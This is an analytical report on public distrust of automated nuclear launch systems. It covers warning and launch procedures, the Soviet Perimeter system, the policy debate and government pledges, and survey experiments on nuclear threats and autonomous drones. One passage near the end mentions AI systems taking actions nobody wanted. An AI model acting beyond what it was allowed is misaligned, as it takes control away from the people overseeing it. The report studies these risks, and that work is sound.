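# Public distrust of automated nuclear launch systems and the evidence on machine and human error

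## How nuclear launch decisions are made and which parts could be automated

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state gets warning of an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Computers have done much of the warning for decades, but in the United States people still decide whether to launch. An automated launch system, once switched on, could launch nuclear weapons without any further human decision. In decision support, software only detects, sorts or recommends, and a person decides.

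The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, found in two samples of British citizens that people tend to think a nuclear accident is more likely when a computer controls the launch. They write that whether this belief is accurate "is open to debate", because people make errors too, and that the answer may change as the technology develops.

Whether people or computers would make launch decisions more reliably remains an open question, mainly because neither has a known failure rate. No state has ever launched a nuclear weapon by mistake, so the human record contains alarming incidents but no mistaken launches from which to calculate a rate. No state is known to have run a fully automated launch system, so there is no record for computers. The terms of the comparison also vary. "A computer" could mean a few fixed rules or a model that learned from data,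 and "a person" could mean a president who has a few minutes to decide and sees only what software has already filtered.

### From detection to launch

The United States watches for missiles with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket engine within a minute or so of ignition and track the missile until the engine burns out a few minutes later. Large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain pick it up later, once it climbs above their horizon. The military looks for agreement between the satellites and radars before it puts high confidence in a warning, a practice it calls dual phenomenology because the two detect different physical phenomena. Sunlight reflecting off high cloud can resemble a rocket plume to an infrared detector, and the rising moon can return a radar echo, but neither would look like a missile on both systems.

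Requiring two kinds of sensors to agree reduces false alarms because the probabilities of independent errors multiply. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that each kind gives a false attack signal on one day in a thousand. If the causes are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. Now suppose that on one day in ten thousand somebody accidentally feeds exercise data into the computer that merges the two reports. The combined false alarm rate is then roughly one day in ten thousand, a hundred times higher than if the errors were independent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that disables several safeguards that were supposed to be independent.

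Cross-checking also has drawbacks. If a warning needs both sensors, a failure in either can hide a real attack, and waiting for the radars uses up time. Sarah Mineiro, a space and defence consultant, put the total time for an intercontinental missile at about 25 to 30 minutes in the *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held by the Washington think tank CSIS. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast leaves less time.

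Much of the detection stage already runs on software. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), US systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results. Machine learning, in which software infers patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, could improve detection. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi also describes comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and searching sensor readings for the unusual patterns that a faulty instrument produces. These uses all support human decisions. An automated launch system would need no new sensors and would take in the same data, including any errors.

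Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado then assess whether the signals mean an attack. The United States already uses older, rule-based AI at this stage to fuse data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 participants from nuclear and AI policy. Newer models could combine more sources faster, but Agahi worries that they may lack the knowledge of the political and military situation needed to decide whether a launch is a genuine threat. An officer can ask why an enemy would open a nuclear war with only five missiles, as Stanislav Petrov did in a Soviet warning bunker in 1983. An automated launch system would have to rely instead on a threshold fixed in advance, such as a number of tracks from a given region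 at a given level of confidence.

If the warning still appears credible after assessment, a conference call brings in senior commanders and then the president, who alone can order nuclear use and needs nobody's agreement. The president chooses from attack options that planners have prepared in advance and that computers already help to model. Mineiro argued that AI could also leave the president more of the available time to decide, by calculating flight paths and characterising the attack sooner. Some participants in the workshop saw the same benefit, but others feared that quick machine analysis might encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict. The group put decision support, planning and targeting among the higher-risk uses of AI, and maintenance among the lower-risk ones.

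At this step, an automated launch system differs from the other options because the leader makes the choice in advance, so nobody has to make it when a warning arrives. As Schwartz and Horowitz point out, people must still design the system, activate it and, if it has an override, refrain from using the override.

After deciding to launch, the president proves his or her identity with a code, and a command centre sends a short encrypted order to the forces. For land-based missiles, two officers in an underground launch centre check the order against codes kept under lock, then turn their keys together. Normally a second crew elsewhere must do the same before a missile leaves its silo. After launch, the guidance is automatic, and nobody can call the missile back. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that AI could help verify identities and signals during this process or defend the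 networks against intruders. A fully automated launch system would write the order itself and would need a way to launch the missiles without the crews, who could otherwise refuse to turn their keys.

None of this automation seems close in the United States. The workshop report describes much of the American system as too old to support AI in operations soon. Scharre and Depp (2026) judge in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some work on cybersecurity continues.

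### "Always" and "never"

American nuclear planners must meet two requirements. As Mineiro put it in the CSIS debate, the weapons must always be available when the president orders their use, and they must never go off by accident or without that order. These requirements conflict because adding a second sensor, key or crew makes a wrongful launch less likely but also adds something that can prevent or delay a legitimate one.

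Errors fall into four kinds, which ordinary talk of a "nuclear accident" runs together.

| Error | What happens | Demand it breaks | What full automation would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The warning system reports an attack when there is none | Neither, by itself | Nobody stands between the alarm and the launch |
| Missed attack | The warning system fails to report a real attack | Always | Nothing happens, unless a leader also keeps the power to order a launch |
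| Mistaken launch | An error sets off nuclear use although the conditions meant to trigger it have not occurred | Never | The risk depends on how often bad data meet the programmed conditions |
| Unauthorised use | Somebody launches without a valid order | Never | Fewer officers are in a position to disobey, and hackers gain a target |

The public's belief is about mistaken launches, but most of the historical evidence is about false alarms. To relate the two, let *f* be the number of false alarms a year that reach the person with launch authority, and *p* the chance that this person acts on one. The expected number of mistaken launches a year by this route is *f* × *p*. A fully automated system has no person to reject a false alarm, so if false data meet its programmed conditions *g* times a year, it launches *g* times a year. Automation is therefore safer on this route only if *g* is smaller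 than *f* × *p*.

Neither a long list of computer faults nor human fallibility settles whether automating launch decisions would be safer. A designer could set the launch conditions so strictly that few of those faults would meet them. People have so far acted on none of the false alarms. To be safer, a machine would need a rate of mistaken launches lower than the frequency of false alarms multiplied by the chance that people act on one, which may be tiny. This calculation also leaves out some routes to disaster, including hacking, disobedience, and a leader who misreads a crisis with no alarm at all.

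### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, is the closest any state is known to have come to building an automated launch system. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once activated, it monitored a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them, it checked whether a communications link to the Soviet leadership was still working. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Some form of it may still be in operation.

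Perimeter therefore automated the detection of an attack and the handover of authority, but left the last step to the official in the bunker, who could in principle have declined. Schwartz and Horowitz call it "semi-autonomous", and in places they treat it as a case of delegation to junior commanders, which seems the better description. Perimeter also required evidence of explosions, so a glitch in a warning satellite could not have satisfied its conditions, since nothing would have shaken the ground or raised the radiation level. The kind of system that Schwartz and Horowitz asked their respondents about lacks this protection because it fires on early warning, before anything has landed. Perimeter's record, as far as anyone outside Russia knows it, is weak evidence of how such a system would behave.

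### Arguments for and against automation

Few scholars want to automate nuclear use. The best-known exceptions are Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who wrote *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). As Schwartz and Horowitz summarize their argument, new weapons such as hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones shorten the time between warning and impact. A first strike might then destroy the American command system before anyone could order a reply, or panic the leadership into a bad decision. They argue that a system that guaranteed retaliation would leave an attacker no hope of escaping it.

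Jessica Cox and Heather Williams make a milder case in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021), arguing that AI can strengthen nuclear stability. Writers who share this view expect AI to make early warning more accurate by processing data more efficiently, and perhaps to find weaknesses in a country's own command system before an enemy does. But Schwartz and Horowitz cite Cox and Williams as relative optimists who still see substantial risk in removing people from decisions about using nuclear weapons. Mineiro likewise endorsed AI in almost every part of the system, but not for releasing the weapons automatically.

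Zachary Kallenborn's *Giving an AI Control of Nuclear Weapons* (2022) raises the simplest objection to automation, that the system may fail. James Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* (2020) adds that automated systems can reproduce the biases of their programmers and society, and that they run so fast that people may not have time to notice and correct a mistake. Other critics point to hacking and to the difficulty of understanding how machine-learning systems reach their outputs. Many also fear automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which would weaken the human check even where one is formally required.

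Paul Scharre, who argued against Mineiro in the CSIS debate, made two further points. He said that an AI that is right 80 or 90 percent of the time may be good enough for reading X-rays but is nowhere near good enough for "always" and "never". He also said that there has been no nuclear war from which to collect training data, so a system might look dependable for years of peacetime and fail in the first real crisis. The first point dates from January 2025 and weakens as models improve. The second does not depend on how capable the model is, but it also applies to people, since no serving officer has been through a nuclear attack. Scharre would reply that people adapt to novel situations better than software does, a claim that crisis experiments can partly test.

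These two camps are mostly answering different questions. Lowther and McGiffin are concerned with making sure retaliation always happens, while Kallenborn and Johnson are concerned with preventing a mistaken launch. Someone could accept both that a Dead Hand would deter attack and that it would raise the risk of a mistaken launch. Schwartz and Horowitz more or less do, since they argue that automation makes nuclear threats more credible but also call it extremely dangerous. Much of the optimists' evidence also concerns decision support, and being better at filtering out false missile tracks doesn't justify letting software launch weapons.

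### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain, France and China have made some public commitment to keep human control over nuclear weapons. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, has made no such pledge. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the four governments have not agreed on what human control means in practice. Participants in its workshop knew of no American guidance for judging which uses of AI in nuclear command are acceptable. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the broad political principle of human control into operational safeguards.

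Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the clearest joint US-Chinese statement on AI and nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024. The White House statement, carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary echoed it. China had until then resisted a public declaration, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*. A US security memorandum from October 2024 had already barred using AI to bypass existing launch procedures. Neither country was thought to be about to hand control to a machine, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), so both gave up little by making the pledge.

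After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, but nothing on human control of nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, then told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), cover major military operations in general and do not mention nuclear weapons.

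Bessent gave this account in an interview, where he also said, as AsiaOne quotes him, that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) China's written account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), presents human control of AI as something Xi called for. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned during the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The sentence from Lima remains the clearest statement about nuclear weapons that both governments have put in writing.

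Even a firm promise of this kind would not restrict the use of AI in decision support. A president who launched because of a mistaken AI assessment would still have kept human control, as the Lima text uses the term. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a state has kept its promise. The workshop participants worried that governments might believe a rival had connected its launchers to its warning sensors even if it had not.

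### Three ways to be right

The public believes that computer control makes a mistaken launch more likely. People can easily be right about whether it raises the risk, how much it raises it, or how high the risk is overall, and still be badly wrong about the other two.

Suppose that in a hypothetical crisis the true chance of a mistaken launch is 0.1 percent if a person controls the weapons and 0.3 percent if a computer does. A survey respondent estimates these chances at 30 and 43 percent. The respondent is right that the computer is more dangerous, but overestimates both chances by a factor of more than a hundred. The respondent also overestimates the difference between them, which is 13 percentage points in the estimates and 0.2 in reality. However, the respondent underestimates the ratio, because the computer is actually three times as dangerous and the estimates make it less than one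 and a half times as dangerous.

The three also require different evidence. Judging direction only requires ranking the two arrangements, so indirect evidence from other fields may be enough. Estimating the size of the difference requires error rates for people and machines on the same task and the same scale. The absolute level is the hardest to estimate because it requires a probability for an event that has never happened, and that probability would depend on the details of the crisis.

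## Survey experiments on automated nuclear threats

The main evidence for the public's belief comes from three survey experiments that Schwartz and Horowitz ran in Britain in 2023 and 2024. They mainly wanted to know whether a country could make a nuclear threat more effective by putting a computer in charge of carrying it out, and accidents were a secondary question.

Threats to start a nuclear war with another nuclear power are hard to believe, because the country that carried one out would invite its own destruction. Thomas Schelling, the strategist whose work these experiments build on, argued that a leader can instead take steps that make war more likely to start even if the leader would not choose to start it. The usual comparison is the game of chicken, in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window so the other can see that he can't swerve. Delegating launch authority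 to junior officers or putting missiles on high alert has some of this effect, but a person must still choose to fire. An automated system can launch without anyone making that choice, and the prospect of retaliation would not stop it unless somebody had programmed it to take that into account.

On this theory, the risk of a mistaken launch might discourage the threatening country's leaders from building the system, but it also gives the other side one more reason to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore included accidents among the predictions they registered before collecting data. They predicted that people would expect more accidents from a computer, although automation bias suggested the opposite. Their reasons were that the technology is new, that people had recently heard about faulty flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX and mistakes by ChatGPT, and that films show nuclear computers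 going wrong. They also cite Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt's *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security* (2021), in which a large majority of 85 experts thought that technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. The experiments could show whether people expected more accidents, but not which of these reasons was responsible.

### The scenario and the two threats

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Respondents first read a version in which Putin only warned NATO not to attack his forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft. Russian early-warning radars and satellites could detect either kind of attack. After answering some questions, respondents read a version with an explicit threat that Russia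 would "immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon" at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries "at the first sign" of either kind of attack.

Respondents were randomly assigned to read one of two versions of the explicit threat. In the human-controlled version, "Putin would make the final decision", and British and American intelligence had confirmed that he had given the order to the Russian military. In the automated version, Putin also announced that the response would be "completely automated". Russia's AI systems would launch a nuclear weapon if its early-warning systems "detect a NATO missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft". A computer would make the final decision instead of Putin, and the intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on.

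Schwartz and Horowitz then asked respondents for the percentage chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. Respondents also rated their support for Britain joining other NATO forces in crossing it, on a seven-point scale. To measure perceived accident risk, the survey asked about the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line.

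The researchers ran Study 1 in September 2023 with 800 British citizens, about 400 for each form of the threat. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, with quotas to match the census on sex, age and ethnicity. Study 2 followed in February 2024 with about 1,060 citizens from the same platform. This time the researchers cut the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might well have an override and they thought the blunt wording could have exaggerated the effect.

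For Study 3, the polling company YouGov surveyed 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024, using the wording from Study 2. About 67 percent were Labour, compared with 61 percent of the House of Commons. Because the sample was small, the researchers showed every MP both forms of the threat, in random order, whereas members of the public had seen only one.

### What the three studies found

| Effect of automation on | Study 1 (800 citizens) | Study 2 (about 1,060 citizens) | Study 3 (117 MPs) |
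|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived accident risk | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.61 points higher, not significant |
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.56 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | Lower, not significant | Lower |

In Study 1, participants who read about the computer rated the risk of an accident more than 13 percentage points higher than those who read about Putin deciding. They also rated deliberate nuclear use 12.3 points more likely if NATO crossed the line, and were more reluctant to cross it. Twenty percent strongly opposed doing so, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. But they did not feel significantly more threatened by Russia or more supportive of military spending. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any explicit nuclear threat had already alarmed people, leaving little room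 for these responses to rise further.

The article reports the difference in perceived accident risk without a confidence interval, but the study's design limits how wide that interval could be. Answers run from 0 to 100, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 50. With 400 people in each group, a 95 percent interval would extend at most about 7 points either side of the estimate, putting its lower end at about 6 points. With a more typical standard deviation of 25 to 30, the interval would run from about 9 to 17 points. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although Prolific's users are volunteers and quotas on three characteristics don't make them a random sample of Britain.

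The article also omits the two averages behind the 13-point difference, which is a more important omission. If perceived accident risk was 5 percent with Putin and 18 percent with the computer, respondents thought an accident was more than three times as likely with the computer. If the averages were 50 and 63 percent, they thought it was only about a quarter more likely. The published result therefore shows which arrangement people think is riskier, and by how many points, but not the ratio between the two risks or how likely people think an accident is overall.

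Respondents in Study 2 also perceived a higher risk of accidents under automation, although the article gives no figure. This is useful confirmation because they were not explicitly told that the computer would make the final decision. The only main result that weakened was willingness to back down, where the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

On average, the MPs put the chance of a mistaken launch at 26.3 percent with Putin in control and 28.2 percent with the computer in control. The reported difference is 1.61 points rather than 1.9, probably because a few MPs answered the question for only one of the two threats. Their average estimate of the chance of deliberate use was about 39 percent in both cases. Yet support for crossing the red line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated, a difference of roughly ten of the 117 MPs.

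The MPs rated the risk of a mistaken Russian nuclear launch as high under both human and computer control. On average, they saw a 26 percent chance of one with a person in charge, which was over nine tenths of the chance they gave with a computer in charge. The 26 percent figure is unreliable as a forecast, since people asked to put a number on something rare and frightening often pick one that means little more than "it could happen", but it does show that these MPs did not think human control was safe.

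In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an essay about the study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call changes of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest" and acknowledge that the results were not fully consistent. They put the effect on the public's estimate of deliberate use at over 13 points, while the article's figure for Study 1 is 12.3. The essay describes a sample of over 1,000 citizens, so the higher figure may come from Study 2.

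### A computer that fires on detection alone

Schwartz and Horowitz interpret the accident result as a lack of trust that the technology will "work as intended". A simpler explanation may be that the computer in the scenario launches as soon as the early-warning system detects something, without anyone checking. In the human-controlled version, Putin would presumably receive warnings from the same sensors but might not believe them.

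Even a respondent who thought computers were excellent and only the sensors ever failed should therefore expect at least as many mistaken launches from the automated version, because Putin could reject some false alarms, while the computer would act on all of them. A report on inadvertent nuclear conflict by the research institute RAND likewise treats the possibility that Russia's Dead Hand falsely indicates an attack as a route to war separate from a false alarm in ordinary early warning.

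This argument covers only mistakes that begin with a false alarm. Putin could also misread a report from the front, or convince himself that a NATO attack was coming when no sensor had detected one. Someone who worried mainly about Putin's judgment could reasonably have given the computer the lower number.

The wording of the trigger is another reason to expect accidents. Putin's red line is the use of NATO missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, but the computer launches in response to "a NATO missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft", with no mention of where or against whom. Under a literal reading, a test launch in the Atlantic or a squadron moving to a base in Poland would be enough. By the survey's definition, the resulting nuclear strike would be a mistake because NATO had not crossed the red line, even though the computer had worked as programmed. Most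 respondents probably took the two conditions to be the same, but those who noticed the difference had good reason to give a higher estimate of the risk of an accident.

The two effects in Study 1 also fit this explanation quite well. Respondents thought the automated system was 12.3 points more likely to launch if NATO crossed the line, and just over 13 points more likely if NATO didn't. The gap between the two probabilities, which roughly measures how well respondents thought a system could tell whether NATO had crossed the line, hardly changed. If people had mainly been thinking of computers that break down, they should also have expected some failures to launch when the line was crossed, which would have lowered the first number. On average, they seem to have expected automation to make a launch more likely in either case, which would help meet the "always" demand on nuclear weapons but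 make the "never" demand harder to meet.

This interpretation rests on only two averages, and other explanations would produce the same pattern. The description of the computer may have frightened people into raising every probability they were asked about. Or they may have expected many breakdowns but thought these mattered less than removing a leader who might be bluffing.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying what triggers a launch. One group might read about a computer that launches on radar data alone, and another about one that, like Perimeter, also needs evidence of a nuclear explosion on Russian soil. If the second group's perceived accident risk was close to the level reported for human control, respondents were probably judging the safeguards. If it was still 13 points higher, a general distrust of computers would be more likely. Experiments on conventional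 autonomous weapons measure such distrust more directly.

Nobody in these studies had to weigh machine faults against human error. Members of the public could not compare the two arrangements because each of them saw only one. Their answers to the accident question combine the risks from broken sensors, bad software, misread reports and Putin's temperament. Someone who answered 40 percent for the computer might have attributed most of that risk to the software, or to the people who chose to switch it on. Schwartz and Horowitz are right to leave open whether the public's belief is accurate, because the answers don't show how much human error respondents had allowed for.

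### Why the MPs may have answered differently

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have more faith than the public in testing and evaluation, the trials a military would run on such a system before relying on it, but the survey contained no question about this. The idea is also odd because the system belonged to Russia, so British MPs would have needed confidence in how thoroughly the Russian military tests its software. Researchers could check the idea by asking both groups how far they trust such tests, or by telling a random half of each group that Russia had tested the system extensively.

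The small sample is another possible explanation, but it probably isn't sufficient. Each MP answered for both threats, and comparing each MP's two answers removes much of the noise. In the same sample, differences of about four points between the vague warning and the explicit threats were statistically significant on the question about deliberate use. If the answers about accidents varied by a similar amount, the 95 percent interval around the 1.61-point difference would run from about −2 to about 6. A study like this could easily miss an effect of three points, but it should have detected one of thirteen.

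There may well be a real difference between the two sets of results, although Schwartz and Horowitz did not test for one. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not by themselves show that the groups differ. Even if a test confirmed a difference, it would not identify the cause, because the studies differed in more than their respondents.

Unlike the public, the MPs saw both threats and may have wanted to look consistent. But Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which this kind of design gives much the same results as showing each person one version, and the MPs still changed their answers about the red line. The wording is a bigger problem. MPs read the softer text from Study 2, so they should be compared with the public in that study, not with the 13-point effect in Study 1. If the unpublished Study 2 effect was 6 points, for example, a good part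 of the apparent disagreement between politicians and voters would be due to a sentence deleted from the Study 1 text.

Trust in testing could explain why the MPs gave almost identical answers about accidents for the two threats, but not why they did the same for deliberate use, since well-tested software should, if anything, make a deliberate launch more certain. Perhaps they doubted that Putin had really given up control. Schwartz and Horowitz raise this problem in their essay, noting that leaders hate to hand over such decisions, that no state would show an enemy its source code to prove it had done so, and that a state that gains from being believed has a reason to bluff. Respondents read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, but politicians may be harder to persuade. An MP who only half believed the computer was in control would give similar numbers for both threats,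 whatever he or she thought of testing.

This kind of doubt fits less well with the drop in support for crossing the red line. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the drop. MPs may have made the same best guess in both cases but been less sure of it when facing a machine they could not bargain with, so they backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought they could defend a retreat to voters more easily by blaming an unprecedented doomsday computer. Either explanation could hold even if MPs did not think a mistaken launch was more likely.

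Schwartz and Horowitz found that their results did not vary consistently with how much respondents said they knew about international relations or AI. This is slight evidence against the idea that expertise makes people less afraid of automation, though people are not very good judges of their own knowledge, and few MPs are experts on nuclear weapons either.

### British opinions of a Russian system

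These experiments always compared a Russian computer with Putin, which could distort the results in either direction. A low opinion of Russian engineering would raise the estimated risk from the computer, while a low opinion of Putin would raise the estimated risk from human control. The same respondents might rate a British system very differently if the alternative were a prime minister they had voted for.

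This limits what the result implies for politics. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents may reduce public support for adopting automated launch systems. That would restrain a government only if its own citizens distrusted its system, and respondents were not asked about their own country's system. The samples better support the suggestion that fear of an accident could help the country making the threat, because the respondents were British and Britain was one of the threat's targets. Schwartz and Horowitz also remark that leaders may be slightly less hesitant to automate than some believe, but they base this on the views of British MPs about a Russian system. The leaders who would decide whether to build such a system in Moscow, Beijing or Washington might see it quite differently.

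The setting also matters, because every respondent imagined a war in progress, with NATO deciding whether to send aircraft towards Russian forces. In those conditions, a sensor could misread many things, and people would have very little time to correct the error. Schwartz and Horowitz say future work should look at situations outside a crisis. The public might or might not see a system as much safer if it sat unused for decades and leaders activated it only when they feared an attack.

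Finally, all three surveys took place between September 2023 and October 2024, when ChatGPT was still fairly new and people often talked about its mistakes. AI systems have since become far more capable and much more widely used, but they have also been in the news for taking actions that nobody wanted. It is hard to guess which of these changes would have the greater effect on answers to the same question today.

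## What public distrust of automated weapons rests on

People may distrust an automated weapon because they expect it to make more mistakes than a person would, or because they think a machine should never decide to kill, however accurate it is. Better evidence about accuracy could ease worries about mistakes, but it would not answer the moral objection. The British experiments on nuclear threats cannot show which reason mattered more. Researchers have studied the question more directly with conventional autonomous weapons, such as drones that choose and attack targets without further human input once activated.

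Survey answers can mix moral objections to automated weapons with doubts about their reliability. Someone who finds the idea of a killing machine repugnant may rate its accident risk as high simply to express disapproval, and researchers could learn little from that answer about how reliable the person thinks computers are.

### The reasons people give

In Ipsos polls for Human Rights Watch, about 61 percent of respondents across many countries opposed autonomous weapons. When Ipsos asked opponents for their reasons in 2020, 66 percent said such weapons would cross a moral line, 53 percent said they would be unaccountable, and only 42 percent said they might malfunction. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, warn that polls like these give no context, so some of the opposition may come from people who dislike war in general.

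Michael Horowitz, who later co-wrote the British nuclear study, found in a 2016 experiment that opposition weakened a good deal when he described autonomous weapons as more effective than the alternatives. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose own poll had found 55 percent of Americans opposed, objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that he had led respondents to think only about military results. In her view, he had measured when people will set moral concerns aside if an expert invites them to. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that he was testing how firm the opposition was, and that it would have looked very firm if military advantages had not shifted it.

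An experiment of this kind can show that people will trade a principle for better results once they are shown those results, but not that they would think of the trade themselves. Most people probably wouldn't. In a survey of 1,000 Americans described by Good Authority, a political science site, those who supported autonomous weapons mostly hoped to save American lives. Almost nobody suggested that the weapons might reduce war crimes against foreign civilians.

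### A choice between two drones

In June 2022, Rosendorf and his co-authors tested the effect of error rates with 999 Americans from the survey platform Prolific. Participants read about a fictional UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot decides what to hit, or an autonomous drone, whose computer program decides. Everyone read that the strike might kill civilians misidentified as targets, then chose a drone.

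The control group received no further information. The other groups read how often each drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents, according to data from previous operations. The researchers kept the stated risks fairly low, guided partly by figures suggesting that about one in eight people killed in US drone strikes was a civilian.

| Stated risk of misidentifying civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
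|---|---|
| No information | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 66% |

Only the 7 percent is a published share. The others follow from the odds ratios in the article.

About 87 percent of those who read that the risks were equal still chose the pilot. If people preferred the pilot only because they expected the computer to make more mistakes, this group should have split roughly evenly. Some may not have believed the data, but most seem to want a human in charge when all else is equal. For about half the sample, though, even a modest difference in risk to civilians outweighed this preference.

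About a third chose the pilot even when the autonomous drone was much safer. They may have objected on principle or distrusted the figures. Widening the safety advantage from modest to large made no significant difference, but each group had about 200 people, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 14.

### How much of the preference comes from expected errors

In a separate survey, 300 other Americans read the control version and estimated the risks. On average, they put the chance of misidentification at about 37 percent for the remote-controlled drone and 55 percent for the autonomous one. This 18-point gap is somewhat larger than the 13 points by which automation raised perceived accident risk in the first British study. The estimate for human control is high, as it was among the British MPs. It is about three times the one-in-eight civilian share of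 drone deaths, although the two measures are not quite the same.

Respondents who thought the autonomous drone relatively safer were more likely to choose it. Each percentage point of difference in perceived safety was associated with about 3.6 percent higher odds of choosing the drone. At that rate, closing the average 18-point gap would nearly double the odds and raise support from 7 percent to 12 or 13 percent. Support rose by almost exactly that much in the main experiment when the researchers told people that the risks were equal. The calculation relies on a correlation, but the two results together suggest that expected errors explain only a small part of the initial preference for the pilot.

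When the autonomous drone had the modest safety advantage, the odds of choosing it were ten times as high as when the risks were equal. The gap in people's own estimates would have to shift by about 65 points to have the same effect. Figures from past operations evidently influenced choices far more than people's own estimates did. Perhaps people were unsure of their estimates, or found it hard to justify sending a drone that, according to the data, was worse at telling civilians from insurgents.

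Rosendorf and his co-authors conclude that, of the concerns they studied, accidents had the strongest link to people's attitudes. This is right in the sense that telling participants about accidents changed more choices than anything else the researchers told them. However, the researchers acknowledge that this effect doesn't make fear of accidents the main cause of the distrust people start with. Most people in the control group who preferred the pilot mentioned mistakes or unreliable technology when they explained their choice in their own words, but people often give a practical reason for a choice they would have made anyway.

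Accountability mattered less than the campaign against these weapons might suggest. One group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians, but this did not significantly increase support. In another survey of 1,037 people, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose the drone.

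The evidence on moral objections is more mixed. In the same survey, 71 percent saw no difference between the drones in respect for human dignity, although 41 percent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a pilot to. A month after the main experiment, the researchers asked 836 of the original participants about dignity, including whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Participants who cared more about dignity had chosen the autonomous drone less often, but the link was not significant among participants who had read that the remote-controlled drone was riskier.

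Another set of three experiments, with a representative sample of Americans, found that greater autonomy made little difference to how reliable people thought a military system was, but reduced the kind of trust they would place in a person. This is evidence against the idea that people distrust autonomous weapons mainly because they expect errors. Horowitz and Sarah Maxey's *Morally Opposed?* (2026), which used two large American surveys, found that many opponents hold a moral conviction, while the views of others depend on results, especially protecting civilians.

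### Other countries and other military uses

Most of this research involved Americans, often with terrorists or insurgents as the target, which may have made people more willing to approve a strike. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Mind over Metal* (2026), varying whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from Peace Research Center Prague, with which three of the researchers have worked, reports that information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries. The type of enemy made no significant difference, and support was higher overall in China.

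For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked about a wider range of military uses of AI. Ipsos conducted the survey early in 2026, with 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

| Use of AI | Average of nine countries | Britain | United States | China |
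|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.27 | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
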